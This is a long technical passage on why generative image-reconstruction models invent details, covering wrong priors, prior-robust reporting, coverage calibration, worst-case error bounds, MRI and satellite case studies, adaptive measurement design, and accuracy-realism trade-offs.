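The main objection to defining faithfulness through feasible sets and posteriors is that both depend on assumptions that may be wrong. An answer is "determined" if it is the same across a class of possibilities that somebody declared, and "95% likely" under a prior that somebody wrote or a network learned. When the class or the prior is wrong, the output can be confidently wrong. Suppose the prior sets the correlation between the two pixels at 0.9 when they are independent. Under that prior, the interval from 4.1 to 5.9 has a 95% chance of containing the left pixel, but it actually contains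 it only 46% of the time. Checking measurement consistency does not reveal the error, because every generated picture matches the measured average of exactly 5.

Feng, Bouman and Freeman found something similar in their study of black-hole images, *Event-horizon-scale Imaging of M87\* under Different Assumptions via Deep Generative Image Priors* (2024). The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, produced the first picture of a black hole in 2019. Its measurements leave so many gaps that infinitely many images fit them, and nobody has a true photograph of a black hole to learn from. To see what a prior contributes, the researchers simulated the telescope's measurements of known images, including one of two separate blobs. For that image, a prior learned from fluid simulations of black holes, which show thin rings, gave reconstructions with a correlation of only 0.49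 to the truth, while a prior learned from photographs of everyday objects reached 0.94. Yet the two fitted the simulated measurements about equally well, scoring 1.00 and 0.96 for one of the two types of data, on a scale where values near 1 indicate a good fit.

Sometimes the evidence exposes a bad prior. In *Active Diffusion-Based Inference for Ill-Posed Inverse Problems under Incomplete Priors* (2026), a diffusion model learns from simulated examples drawn from a guessed range of values. If the true value lies outside that range, the model has to extrapolate and its posterior variance grows, which can serve as a warning. *When the Prior Is Wrong* (2026) notes that most methods based on diffusion models treat the learned prior as correct. It proposes PIVOT, which considers a family of altered priors and gives more weight to those that make the actual observation more probable.

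For a linear forward model, though, the factorization sets a limit on any such check. The probability of a reading is

p(y) = ∫ p(y | α) p(α) dα,

and the prior for the unmeasured part, p(β | α), does not appear in it. Two priors that agree about the measured part and disagree about everything else will receive the same score from any data whatsoever. Evidence can therefore expose a wrong prior only if the prior is also wrong about what the instrument measures. PIVOT has a further limitation, which *When the Prior Is Wrong* states openly: a preference for one altered prior does not establish that it is the only explanation of the mismatch.

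A wrong forward model causes the same kind of problem. It can make even the measured part wrong, as with the sensor that weights its two pixels unequally.

### Reporting what holds under every prior

One reply to the objection is to state the class of possibilities and report only what holds for all of them. Giacomini and Kitagawa formalize this. They use a single prior for the measured part, since data will revise it, but allow any prior for the unmeasured part, as long as it is limited to the answers that fit. Each of these priors leads to a posterior, and for any statement about the answer, they report the lowest and highest probabilities across the posteriors.

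The statement's lowest probability is the posterior probability that α takes a value for which every allowed answer makes the statement true. Its highest probability is the posterior probability that α takes a value for which at least one allowed answer makes it true.

Suppose pixels cannot be negative, and a noisy reading gives a bell-curve posterior for their average, centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the average is α, the left pixel can be anything from 0 to 2α. The next table compares the full range with the single prior whose correlation is 0.9.

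| Statement | Single prior | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left pixel is below 12 | about 100% | 98% | 100% |
| The left pixel is below 6 | 93% | about 0% | 100% |
| The left pixel is brighter than the right | 50% | 0% | 100% |

The 98% in the top row comes from the measurement and the rule that brightness can't be negative, while the 93% in the second row comes almost entirely from the prior. But a user who saw only the single-prior column would find them equally reassuring.

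The lowest probability is a natural graded version of "determined". Without noise, it equals 1 if the statement holds throughout the feasible set and 0 otherwise, which matches the yes-or-no definition. With noise, it can take values in between. Disclosure can also be graded by giving the single-prior probability together with the range. Giacomini and Kitagawa recommend reporting both, so that readers can separate the information in the data from what the prior added.

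They also measure how much precision the prior supplies, as one minus the width of the single-prior interval divided by the width of the interval that is valid for every prior. If the average is exactly 5, the left pixel must lie between 0 and 10, because pixel values can't be negative. The prior with correlation 0.9 gives a 95% interval 1.75 wide, which is 82% narrower than that range. With independent pixels, the interval is 45% narrower.

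In Giacomini and Kitagawa's application, a model of the effects of monetary policy, assumptions about the signs of the effects settled very little, and the standard results mostly reflected the unrevisable prior. Adding stronger assumptions made the prior matter less. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) describes a more encouraging case, the effects of disruptions to oil supply. There, the data and assumptions left so little room that the standard intervals were similar to those valid for every prior. So allowing every prior does not always leave every answer possible.

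For images, the conclusions often depend on which rules are assumed. Without the rule against negative brightness, the left pixel could take any value, and the lowest probability that it is below 12 would be zero. With a rule that neighbouring pixels differ by at most 1, the left pixel would be nearly determined. Declaring the class lets other people see and dispute these rules, but does not show that they are true. Giacomini and Kitagawa offer a partial check: compute the probability that some allowed answer fits the data at all. A clearly negative average would cast doubt on the rule against negative brightness, but no average could cast doubt on the rule about neighbouring pixels, because the sensor does not measure their difference.

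### Changing the prior to see what survives

Qiu proposes a weaker test than agreement under every prior. A feature is relatively evidence-supported if it persists under plausible changes of prior but changes predictably when the observation changes. It is prior-supported if it varies strongly between equally plausible priors, or between samples from one posterior. To apply the test, one reruns the reconstruction with a different learned prior, a different random seed or a slightly different forward model, and checks which features stay the same.

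Feng and colleagues did this with real measurements of the black hole in the galaxy M87, taken on four days in April 2017. They used four priors. Two came from simulations of black holes, one based on fluid flow and the other on a simplified crescent shape. The third came from photographs of everyday objects and the fourth from photographs of celebrities' faces. They chose the faces as a deliberately absurd prior, to show the effect of strong and probably false assumptions.

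All four priors led to images that fitted the data and showed a ring. Even the prior trained on faces produced one, by placing an eye where the ring should be. A faint bright patch southwest of the ring appeared with the priors based on everyday objects, faces and fluid simulations, but not with the crescent model. By Qiu's test, the ring is evidence-supported and the patch is at least partly prior-supported.

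The study also shows why the uncertainty reported under one prior is a poor guide. Uncertainty shrank as the priors became more restrictive, although the data stayed the same. On 10 April, the day with the fewest measurements, the prior trained on everyday objects gave its most uncertain images, as it should, but the two black-hole priors showed no increase in uncertainty. The prior trained on faces was more reassuring, because its mismatch with the data often produced two competing kinds of image instead of a single kind with low uncertainty.

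A feature that survives four priors is less well supported than one that survives every possible prior, because the four may share an assumption. All four had learned from images of compact objects, and the reconstruction had a limited field of view. Feng and colleagues suggest that, within such a field, the statistics common to ordinary photographs may be enough to bring out the ring. Even a prior that seems neutral can distort the reconstruction. In a test with a smooth crescent, the prior trained on everyday objects produced a boxy shape with a sharp corner, probably because photographs contain many horizontal and vertical edges. The corner disappeared when the researchers warped the training photographs. Someone who had compared only priors that favored straight edges could have mistaken the corner for something in the data.

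A feature can fail the test and still be true. The patch to the southwest may be real, and the comparison does not give the probability that it is. The comparison also depends on someone's judgment of which priors are plausible, which is itself a kind of prior.

### Reshaping the posterior

*Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models* (Carzon, Masserano and colleagues, 2025) starts from a problem that arises even when the prior is right. A 90% interval from a correct posterior contains the truth 90% of the time on average over the prior, but for a particular object the chance can be far higher or lower.

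One example has a single unknown number θ. The prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 1, and the instrument's reading is θ plus noise of variance 1. The posterior then centres on half the reading, because the prior pulls every estimate towards 0. If the true value is 0, the 90% posterior interval contains it 98% of the time. If the true value is 4, the interval contains it only about 5% of the time. Values near 4 are so rare under the prior that these failures hardly affect the average coverage, but a scientist studying an unusual star cannot rely on that average.

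Their protocol, Frequentist-Bayes or FreB, aims at 90% for every true value.

1. Train a generative model and use its posterior density as a score for how well each candidate value θ goes with an observation.
2. Collect calibration examples with known answers that cover the whole range of θ. Use them to learn, for each θ, which scores are normal when θ is the truth.
3. For a new observation, give each θ a p-value, which is the share of observations produced by that θ that would score as low or lower.
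4. Keep every θ with a p-value above 10%. These values form the 90% confidence region.
5. Use separate examples to check how often the regions contain the truth in each part of the range.

A value that is rare in the training data gets low scores even when it is true. Comparing its score with the scores it gets on other observations produced by the same value corrects for this. Carzon and colleagues prove that if the calibration and target data follow the same likelihood, the regions reach the stated coverage for every true value as the number of calibration examples grows, whatever the prior. When the training data also match the target data, the regions are the smallest on average of any with this guarantee. Conformal prediction, a related technique, guarantees coverage only on average across true values.

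The researchers tested the protocol on three problems in astronomy. In the first, a model reconstructed the energy and direction of gamma rays from the particle showers they cause in the atmosphere. It had learned from simulated showers resembling those from the Crab Nebula. Its ordinary 90% regions contained the truth 86% of the time for the Crab Nebula, 81% for the galaxy Markarian 421 and 73% for a hypothetical dark-matter signal, which has more very-high-energy rays. After reshaping, coverage was about 90% for all three sources.

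The second problem was to infer five properties of a star from its brightness at different wavelengths, using two rival models of the Milky Way as priors. The two priors led to conflicting conclusions, and for the example star, both 90% regions had almost no chance of containing all five true values. Reshaping the regions raised both chances to about 90%. In the third problem, the model had learned mainly from bright giant stars, and its regions almost never contained the true properties of stars like the Sun. The researchers then used data they had withheld from training to stand in for a follow-up survey. This restored 90% coverage but made the regions larger for the kinds of star that were scarce in the training data.

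These results answer much of the wrong-prior objection for quantities that affect the measurement, even weakly, but they don't help with quantities that have no effect on it. If the average of two non-negative pixels is exactly 5, every value of the left pixel from 0 to 10 gives the same reading. A method that must include each of those values 90% of the time has to return, on average, at least 90% of the range. Such an interval is valid, but it adds almost nothing to what the user could already infer from the average and the rule against negative brightness.

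The case studies also involved three to five physical quantities, far fewer than the thousands of pixels in a scan. The guarantee requires calibration examples that follow the same physical process as the real data. In the gamma-ray study, all the showers came from one simulation program with an idealized detector that recorded every particle reaching the ground. The 90% coverage therefore applies to that simulated detector, and a real detector would need calibration examples that reflect its own errors.

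## Can a better model stop inventing details?

Reshaping a posterior adds no information about the unmeasured parts of an image. A stronger model, with a larger network and more training data, often guesses those parts better, but when more than one answer is consistent with the evidence, there is a limit on how well any model can do. This limit follows from a short geometrical argument.

### The half-distance bound

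Suppose two possible truths, x and x′, produce exactly the same measurement y. The model receives only y, so it returns the same output z whichever of them is true. By the triangle inequality,

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − z‖ + ‖z − x′‖.

The two errors on the right add up to at least the distance between the truths, so one of them must be at least half that distance.

The sensor that records only the average of two pixels gives a reading of 5 for both (6, 4) and (3, 7), two pictures that lie 4.24 apart. Whatever a model returns for that reading, it will be off by at least 2.12 for one of them. The output (4.5, 5.5) is off by 2.12 for both, while the output (6, 4) is exactly right for one picture and off by 4.24 for the other. Choosing an output at random does not help, because the average errors for the two pictures still add up to at least 4.24.

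The feasible set usually has more than two members, and its diameter is the largest distance between any two of them. Applying the argument to the two members farthest apart shows that every model has a worst-case error of at least half the diameter. If a model's output belongs to the feasible set, its worst-case error is also at most the diameter. The lowest possible worst-case error is sometimes more than half the diameter. For example, if the feasible set is the three corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, the best single output is the centre, which is 0.58 from each corner.

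Iagaru and colleagues call the largest diameter that any measurement can produce the worst-case kernel size, "kernel" being another name for the null space:

Kersize = sup ‖x − x′‖, over all x, x′, e, e′ with F(x, e) = F(x′, e′).

Noise increases the kernel size, because two truths count as sharing a measurement if some allowed noise could make their measurements coincide. In the digit experiment, the kernel size was zero without noise and grew as the researchers added noise.

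The bound concerns the worst case, so models can still improve on average. If 8s are three times as common as 3s, a model that always draws an 8 from the blurred photograph will be right three quarters of the time. No model can do better on that photograph, and one with a poor prior will do worse.

### How accuracy on one image causes an error on another

Two patients might have identical brains except that one has a small cyst, which leaves almost no trace in the scanner's data. Because the data are practically the same for both patients, a model that perfectly reconstructs the brain with the cyst will also draw a cyst in the healthy brain.

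Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *The Troublesome Kernel*. If a detail barely shows in the measurements and a model reconstructs an image containing it too accurately, the model will add the detail to reconstructions of an image that lacks it. Their theorem covers linear forward models. Iagaru and colleagues extend it to nonlinear models with additive noise, y = f(x) + e, and prove a converse.

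They define detail transfer for a true image x and a false detail x_det, where x + x_det is also a realistic image. A model transfers the detail at size η if, for every noise vector in some chosen set, its output is within η of x + x_det and at least η from x, and for at least one of those vectors its output is exactly x + x_det. The detail can also be an omission, as when x contains a tumour and x + x_det does not.

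Iagaru and colleagues call every such transfer a hallucination, whether or not anyone warns the user. Under the three-part definition, a transferred detail that fits the measurement is a hallucination only if someone presents it as determined by the evidence.

A model with measurement consistency can transfer only details that have little effect on the measurement. Suppose the noise is always smaller than ε. The measurement is then within ε of f(x), because x is the truth, and within ε of f(x + x_det), because the output fits the measurement. So f(x) and f(x + x_det) are less than 2ε apart. Detail transfer therefore cannot add a tumour to a consistent reconstruction, or remove one from it, if the tumour changes the data by more than 2ε.

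The main theorem of Iagaru and colleagues gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a transfer. It assumes that the model's outputs are realistic and consistent and that η is at most half the size of the detail. The model then transfers x_det to x if and only if it meets two conditions when it reconstructs x + x_det:

1. For at least one noise vector in a suitably shifted set, it returns x + x_det exactly.
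2. For every noise vector in that set, its error is at most η.

The proof uses the fact that the same data can arise in two ways. The measurement f(x) + e equals f(x + x_det) + e′, where e′ = e − [f(x + x_det) − f(x)]. In the example, the data could come from a healthy brain with noise e or from a brain with a cyst and slightly different noise e′. If the output is within η of the brain with the cyst, it must be at least ‖x_det‖ − η from the healthy brain. That distance is at least η because η is at most half of ‖x_det‖.

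A developer can look for transfers without knowing the truth about any new patient. The developer takes a known image with a cyst, removes the cyst, and checks that the result looks realistic and has nearly the same measurement. If so, and if the model reconstructs the original accurately under noise, it will also draw the cyst for someone who doesn't have one. The theorem doesn't establish how often such a person turns up.

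### Accuracy against stability

If a detail leaves a faint trace in the data, a model could in principle use the trace to get the image right whether or not the detail is present. But its output would then have to change a lot in response to tiny changes in the data.

Suppose the two-pixel sensor has its second reading, which is only one hundredth of the contrast. That reading is 0.02 for the picture (6, 4) and −0.04 for (3, 7), a difference of 0.06. A model that reconstructs both pictures correctly must change its output by 4.24 between them, about 71 times the change in the reading. Noise of 0.06 in that reading would change the output just as much.

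More generally, suppose a model's error is at most η on both x and x′, whose measurements lie a distance δ apart. Its outputs must then be at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2η apart, so the amplification factor α in the stability inequality has to satisfy

α ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / δ.

If an engineer limits α to 10, the outputs for the two pictures can differ by at most 0.6. The errors on the two pictures then add up to at least 3.64, so one of them is at least 1.82. Gottschling and colleagues describe this trade-off between accuracy and stability. When the details are faint, a model that is accurate on both pictures must be sensitive to noise.

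Training for stability therefore doesn't remove the problem. A common technique, jittering, adds random noise to the training inputs so that the network learns to ignore it. Iagaru and colleagues show that a model transfers details if its outputs are realistic and barely change as the noise varies, because it ignores the faint trace along with the noise. They add that training with noise can make a model less accurate, which may incidentally prevent some transfers, since a transfer requires high accuracy on the image with the detail.

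A similar result holds for consistent models. Let D be the diameter of the feasible set for some measurement, and choose any η smaller than D/2. If a model's outputs are realistic and consistent, and its outputs for that measurement all lie within η of one another, then the model transfers some detail at size η. For a model with a single output z, the proof first places z in the feasible set, since z is realistic and consistent. By the half-distance bound, some other member x lies at least D/2 from z, and if x is the truth, z − x is a false detail.

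Iagaru and colleagues summarise this as "Transfer of Small Details is Inevitable", where "small" means only that η is small compared with the diameter. The false detail has size at least D/2, and for the blurred digit it could be the whole left side of an 8.

The theorem's conditions also show how a model can avoid a transfer. It can give up realism and return a grey blend of the 3 and the 8, though the blend has drawbacks that matter when choosing which single output to show. Or it can return both digits, since the theorem applies only when all the outputs lie close together. Iagaru and colleagues score a set of outputs by its worst member, so on their measure the pair's error equals the distance between the digits, twice the error of the blend. Yet a bank clerk can see from the pair exactly which digits are consistent with the photograph. The theorem limits what a model can achieve with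 one confident answer, but it does not prevent a model from being faithful.

*Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a 2025 review for doctors, states that no reconstruction can combine perfect accuracy, stability and freedom from hallucination. This is true when the feasible sets are wide. When the evidence leaves only nearly identical images, the same mathematics implies that a realistic and consistent model cannot transfer a detail larger than the kernel size. Whether the review's claim applies therefore depends on how wide the feasible sets are in practice.

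### Estimating the limit from known images

Iagaru and colleagues estimate the diameter from a collection of known images. Their method has four steps:

1. Put every image in the collection through the forward model to get its noise-free measurement.
2. For a new measurement, keep the images whose noise-free measurements match it to within the noise. These form an approximate feasible set.
3. Compute the distance between every two images in that set.
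4. Report the largest distance, along with the two images that produced it.

No model, current or future, can have a worst-case error below half the reported distance. A person should also look at the two images, because a large distance may not reflect an important difference. The researchers recommend measuring distance only within a region of interest.

The estimate can be too low but never too high, because the collection may lack images that would widen the feasible set, and adding images can never reduce the largest distance. Iagaru and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true diameter as the collection grows, if every part of the class of possible truths has some chance of being sampled. A large estimate is therefore solid evidence of ambiguity, given the forward model and the noise level, while a small one may only reflect a small collection. If no image in the collection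 matches the measurement, the method gives no estimate.

The researchers looked for accidental matches among more than 16,500 brain MRI images from fastMRI, a public collection of scans. They simulated a scan that keeps about one line in eight, including the 22 central lines. They found no matches, since even the closest measurements differed by more than noise could plausibly explain. Whole brain images vary in too many ways for a search through thousands of them to find a match.

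The task was to sharpen images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission, from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5. With only 179 pairs of images, whole scenes were very unlikely to match, so the researchers split them into more than 160,000 patches, each 40 by 40 metres. Many of these patches had a match. In some places, one low-resolution patch could show either forest or farmland.

The drawback of splitting the scene is that it discards each part's surroundings. For example, a field in the middle of a forest is unlikely, and a model that processes the whole scene can account for that through its prior.

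The researchers also used the patches to compare an actual model with the limit. They took a diffusion model's first output for each patch and measured its distance from the two most different images in the approximate feasible set. The larger distance was often close to half the diameter, the lowest value possible. According to Iagaru and colleagues, the model achieved this by staying near the middle of the feasible set and so avoiding sharp detail. Its outputs on these patches were comparable to the grey blend of the 3 and the 8.

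### Testing a single detail

A radiologist looking at a reconstruction usually has a narrower question, such as whether a cyst is real or whether the model has missed one. Iagaru and colleagues offer a second method for this, which works for a known linear forward model:

1. Check that the reconstruction looks realistic and fits the measurement.
2. Choose a replacement for the region in question from another image, such as a cyst to add or healthy tissue to cover one.
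3. Take the difference between the replacement and the reconstruction, and keep only the part that lies in the null space. This removes everything that would change the noise-free measurement.
4. Blend what remains into the reconstruction, smoothing the edges.
5. Look at the result.

If the altered image is realistic and shows something different, it could also be the true image, and the measurement cannot distinguish it from the reconstruction. If step 3 turned the replacement into an unrecognizable smear, the scanner would have recorded the change, so the radiologist can trust the reconstruction on that point.

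The researchers tried this on the brain images with a U-Net, a type of network Bhadra and colleagues also tested. They added blood vessels to one image, removed them from another, replaced the central ventricle (a fluid-filled cavity) in a third, and added a cyst of the pineal gland to a fourth. All four altered images looked realistic, but when the researchers simulated scans of them, the U-Net's reconstructions showed none of the changes, so a patient who had that cyst would have received a scan without it.

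By contrast, much of a larger mass lay outside the null space, so the version left after step 3 looked very unlike the original. A consistent model could not have invented or hidden the original mass, but Iagaru and colleagues were unsure whether the distorted version could also pass for a realistic abnormality.

The researchers found a similar difference with satellite images. They could change buildings from good condition to bad without noticeably altering the low-resolution image, so no model can tell the buildings' condition from that image alone. When they tried to remove a group of houses, the null-space part of the edit only blurred them, so the satellite data do support the presence of houses there.

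For one altered brain image, they also reran the U-Net ten times with a little noise added. In the altered region, its outputs differed from the first reconstruction by at most 0.000013 per pixel, but from the assumed truth by about 0.00125, nearly a hundred times as much. The U-Net made the same mistake every time, so rerunning a stable model with slightly different noise is a poor way to find what it has missed.

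The researchers automatically swapped the central ventricle in 2,000 images to see how large such errors are overall, and kept the 1,686 pairs that passed their checks. The U-Net's worst error on a pair was rarely as low as the limit, which is half the distance between the two images, but it was of the same order of magnitude. Its output usually matched neither image. A better network could bring the error down to the limit, but not below it.

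The test has two weaknesses. It examines one replacement at a time, so if step 3 removes one cyst, that doesn't rule out a cyst with a different shape. It also handles noise imperfectly. When the two-pixel sensor has both readings, its null space contains only zero, so step 3 would delete every replacement. This would imply that the data determine the whole image, even though noise can hide the weak contrast reading. Using the generalized null space of Bhadra and colleagues would be one way to correct this.

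### What happens when hospitals speed up scans

MRI scans are slow, but hospitals can shorten them by leaving out lines of data and using a neural network to fill them in. Every image that fits the full data also fits any part of it, so with the same noise, leaving out lines can enlarge the feasible set but never shrink it. Haller (2025), in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, warns of invented or disappearing lesions at very high acceleration. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* also links stronger acceleration to a higher risk of hallucination.

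Better networks have not removed the problem so far. In 2020, the organisers of a public competition on the fastMRI data reported hallucinations even in the highest-ranked entries. *Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology* (Hakim, Rohner and colleagues, 2025) compared standard brain scans with accelerated ones reconstructed by a commercial deep-learning program. In the results that Iagaru and colleagues quote, 84.8% of the accelerated sequences had new artifacts, often in the brainstem and deep grey matter, and existing artifacts were more pronounced in 27.3%.

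The 84.8% is a share of sequences, not of patients or lesions. A sequence is a series of images made with particular scanner settings, and an examination normally includes several. "Artifact" is also a broader term than "hallucination", since it covers distortions that no radiologist would mistake for anatomy. And because the accelerated scans differed from the standard ones in both data and software, we can't tell from the comparison which artifacts came from a learned prior. For these reasons, the figure shouldn't be read as the rate at which the program invents anatomy.

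In two patients, however, the accelerated images showed worrying artifacts: new features in the temporal lobes that could have been mistaken for disease. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, confirmed that there were no lesions there.

The accelerated images were rated good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and the same as or better than the standard images in 95.7% of sequences, but they showed the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum less clearly. This makes ratings of image quality weak evidence about whether a model invents details. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* (2025) reports a favourable comparison for software from the same product family, based on 113 pairs of sequences from 26 patients. Four neuroradiologists rated the images on a five-point scale without knowing which were accelerated. The two studies are compatible,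 because a sharp image with little noise can still contain a false structure.

The University Institute of Diagnostic and Interventional Neuroradiology at the University of Bern, which ran the brain study, reports that the accelerated scans preserve image quality and the visibility of lesions. But it advises using them selectively, with particular caution in screening for epilepsy and when doctors suspect brainstem disease.

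### Choosing what to measure next

In the two patients from Bern, further measurements resolved what was uncertain in the accelerated images. A hospital that cannot do a full scan can still choose which measurements to make, and some choices leave the model much less to invent than others.

Jin, Li and Li (2026), in *Measurement Geometry and Design for Trustworthy Generative Inverse Problems*, start from the changes that a prior considers plausible. Most changes to the pixels of a 9 produce something that is no longer a digit, while a few, such as slanting the stem or opening the loop, produce another believable digit. Let the columns of a matrix U be perpendicular directions, each of length 1, that together describe the small plausible changes around an image x. The researchers define

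α(A; x) = σ_min(AU),

where σ_min is the smallest singular value. This α, which is unrelated to the amplification factor above, shows how strongly the instrument registers the plausible change that it registers least.

The value of α depends on both the instrument and the prior. For the sensor that averages two pixels, α is about 0.71 if the prior allows only changes that brighten or darken both pixels equally. If the prior also allows one pixel to brighten while the other darkens by the same amount, α is zero, because the sensor doesn't register that change.

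Jin and colleagues prove that α controls the error. In the simplest case, where the solver finds the best answer exactly,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ 2‖e‖ / α.

With noise of size 0.05 and pixels that always change together, the two-pixel reconstruction is off by at most about 0.14. As α approaches zero, the error bound grows without limit.

This version requires that the output differ from the truth only by a plausible change, and that it be no more probable than the truth under the prior. A prior learned from healthy brains could violate the second requirement for a patient with a rare tumour. The full theorem allows the output to be somewhat more probable than the truth, but only if α is large enough to outweigh the difference, and it also covers outputs that deviate from plausible images. Both versions are local, meaning that they assume the reconstruction is already near the truth, so they do not rule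 out a very different image that also fits the evidence.

Jin and colleagues gave a diffusion model every fourth row of images of handwritten digits, seven rows per image, and had it fill in the rest. It completed some digits correctly but turned a 9 into a convincing 7, because the rows it received did not distinguish the two. With the same model and number of rows, the outcome depended on which rows it received.

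The researchers then tested 13 fixed choices of seven rows on 12 images. Higher values of α went with lower errors, with a correlation of −0.48. The correlation was −0.58 for a broader score that takes all the plausible directions into account:

S = log det(UᵀAᵀAU + τI).

Here τ is a small positive number that keeps the determinant above zero. A new measurement raises the score more if it registers changes the instrument has so far missed. For the two-pixel sensor, suppose that every change is plausible and τ is 0.001. A second reading of the average raises the determinant only from 0.0005 to 0.001, but a reading of the left pixel alone raises it to about 0.25. The correlations are moderate and come from few images, so the score is more useful for choosing measurements than for predicting the error of a particular reconstruction.

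Jin and colleagues use the score to choose measurements for each image separately:

1. Make a first set of measurements.
2. Generate several reconstructions that fit them.
3. Find the main directions in which these reconstructions differ.
4. Add the available measurement that raises the score the most, and repeat until the budget runs out.
5. Reconstruct the image from all the measurements.

If the reconstructions in step 2 include both 7s and 9s, the procedure favours a row crossing the strokes that distinguish them. An ambiguity map would show where the reconstructions differ, and this procedure also chooses a measurement that reduces those differences. It needs neither the true image nor a separate network trained to choose measurements.

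The next table gives average errors for 100 test images in each of three tasks. In the digit task, the budget was 11 rows. In the second task, the researchers simulated X-ray measurements of digits from 14 angles, as in a CT scanner. In the MRI task, they kept 53 lines, about one in six. Errors are relative to the size of the image, and every method within a task used the same budget and reconstruction model.

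| Task | Evenly spaced measurements | Best other non-adaptive choice | Measurements chosen for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of a digit | 0.250 | 0.183 | 0.150 |
| Simulated CT of a digit | 0.323 | 0.321 | 0.315 |
| MRI | 0.119 | 0.066 | 0.062 |

Choosing measurements for each image gave the lowest error in all three tasks, but it made a large difference only for rows of digits. In MRI, most of the improvement came from an established way of spacing the lines, which samples low spatial frequencies more densely than high ones, and the adaptive method added a little more. The MRI test was also easier than a real one, because the test images came from a generative model rather than from patients. The errors are averages over whole images, so they do not show how many false structures disappeared.

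The procedure can resolve only the ambiguities that its prior produces. If a model was trained on healthy brains, all the reconstructions in step 2 may show healthy tissue where the patient has a tumour. They will then agree there, so the procedure will take its remaining measurements elsewhere.

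## If only one output can be shown, which should it be?

Sometimes no further measurement is possible and only one picture can be shown. The posterior still contains many possible pictures, so a developer needs a rule for producing one output. One option is the posterior mean, which averages the possible pictures, weighted by their probabilities. Another is the posterior mode, the most probable picture, also called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The third is a posterior sample, a picture drawn at random according to the posterior probabilities.

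### Mean, mode and sample

Suppose exactly two sharp pictures fit the blurred photograph of a digit, an 8 with posterior probability ¾ and a 3 with posterior probability ¼. Let the squared distance between them be 1.

| Rule | Output | Average squared error | Chance of being exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | An 8 whose left-hand strokes are only three-quarters dark | 0.19 | 0% |
| Mode | Always the 8 | 0.25 | 75% |
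| Sample | The 8 three times in four, otherwise the 3 | 0.38 | 62.5% |

The mean is best under squared error, which penalises one large miss more than several small ones, and the mode is best under 0-1 loss, which penalises all wrong answers equally, however close. The sample minimises neither loss. Its advantage is that, over many photographs, it returns 3s and 8s in the right proportions, whereas the mode never returns a 3 from a photograph like this one.

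For any posterior, a sample's average squared error is exactly twice the mean's. This is because, given the evidence, the truth and the sample are independent draws from the same distribution, and the average squared distance between two such draws is twice that between one draw and the distribution's mean. The sample is sharp because it is one complete picture. Whatever the evidence determines is the same in every sample, and the other details are invented.

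The mean is blurred because it averages images whose edges lie in different places. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, point out that an average of valid images need not be a valid image. Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026), in *Flow Map Denoisers*, give an example with two separate clusters of plausible answers, where the mean falls between them.

The blur shows roughly where the possible pictures disagree, but a viewer can't tell an averaged edge from one that is actually soft. A lesion with a posterior probability of 2% would appear in the mean at 2% of its contrast, too faint to see. The mean can also be unfaithful. If real strokes are either dark or absent, the evidence rules out a stroke that is three-quarters dark, so presenting the grey 8 as a picture of the digit breaks agreement.

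A less obvious weakness of the mode is that it can belong to an improbable category. Blau and Michaeli took 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blank images, added noise to images drawn from this collection, and restored them. As the noise increased, the mode was more often a blank. Digits were ten times as common as blanks overall, but each digit has its own shape while all the blanks are identical, so a blank was about 5,400 times as probable as any particular picture of a digit. A bank that wants to know which digit is on a cheque should compare the total probability of all possible 8s with that of all possible 3s, because the single most probable picture may not show the most probable digit.

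Diffusion models behave similarly. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, started from noisy images and searched for the clean images to which a model gave the highest probability density. They found blank images when the noise was high, cartoon-like drawings when it was moderate and blurry pictures when it was low, although the training data contained no cartoons. Ordinary sampling never produced images with such high densities. A biased coin shows how sampling can miss the most probable outcome. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but that sequence will practically never occur because there are so many more sequences with about 600 heads.

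The right choice depends on what the user will do with the output. The mean suits someone who wants to estimate brightness with the smallest typical error. The most probable category suits someone who must name a digit. A sample suits a poster, where the picture must look real but nobody will rely on its details.

### The price of realism

Blau and Michaeli proved that accuracy and realism conflict in general. They define distortion as the average difference between the output and the truth, by any chosen measure. They define perceptual quality by how well an ideal observer could tell outputs from real images. If half the images are real, the observer's chance of being right is

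½ + ½ d(real, output),

where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical, which leaves the observer guessing, and 1 if they do not overlap.

Blau and Michaeli proved that lowering the permitted distortion can never improve the best achievable realism, and will usually worsen it. This holds for every measure of distortion, so choosing a different one does not remove the conflict. For squared error, perfect realism requires at most twice the minimum error, because a posterior sample is perfectly realistic and has twice that minimum. They also compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold. On all six error measures they tried, no program combined very low error with very high realism. The most realistic programs had nearly twice the squared error of the most accurate ones.

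Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact curve for squared error. They measure realism by the Wasserstein-2 distance P, which reflects how far one would have to move the outputs to give them the same distribution as real images. A larger P means less realism, and P = 0 is perfect. The lowest possible error is

D(P) = D\* + (P\* − P)²,

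where D\* is the error of the posterior mean and P\* is its distance from perfect realism. Beyond P\* the error stays at D\*.

The formula implies that posterior sampling often adds more error than necessary. For the earlier example of a single unknown number whose prior and noise both have variance 1, the posterior mean is half the reading and has an average squared error of 0.5. Its outputs vary too little, with a variance of 0.5. Multiplying the reading by 0.71 instead of 0.5 gives outputs with a variance of 1, like the real values, and raises the error only to 0.59, compared with 1.0 for a posterior sample.

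Realism adds this little error only if the outputs are judged together, without the readings. An observer who also saw the readings would notice that a reading of 2 always produces an output of 1.41. The true values behind such readings are spread around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.71.

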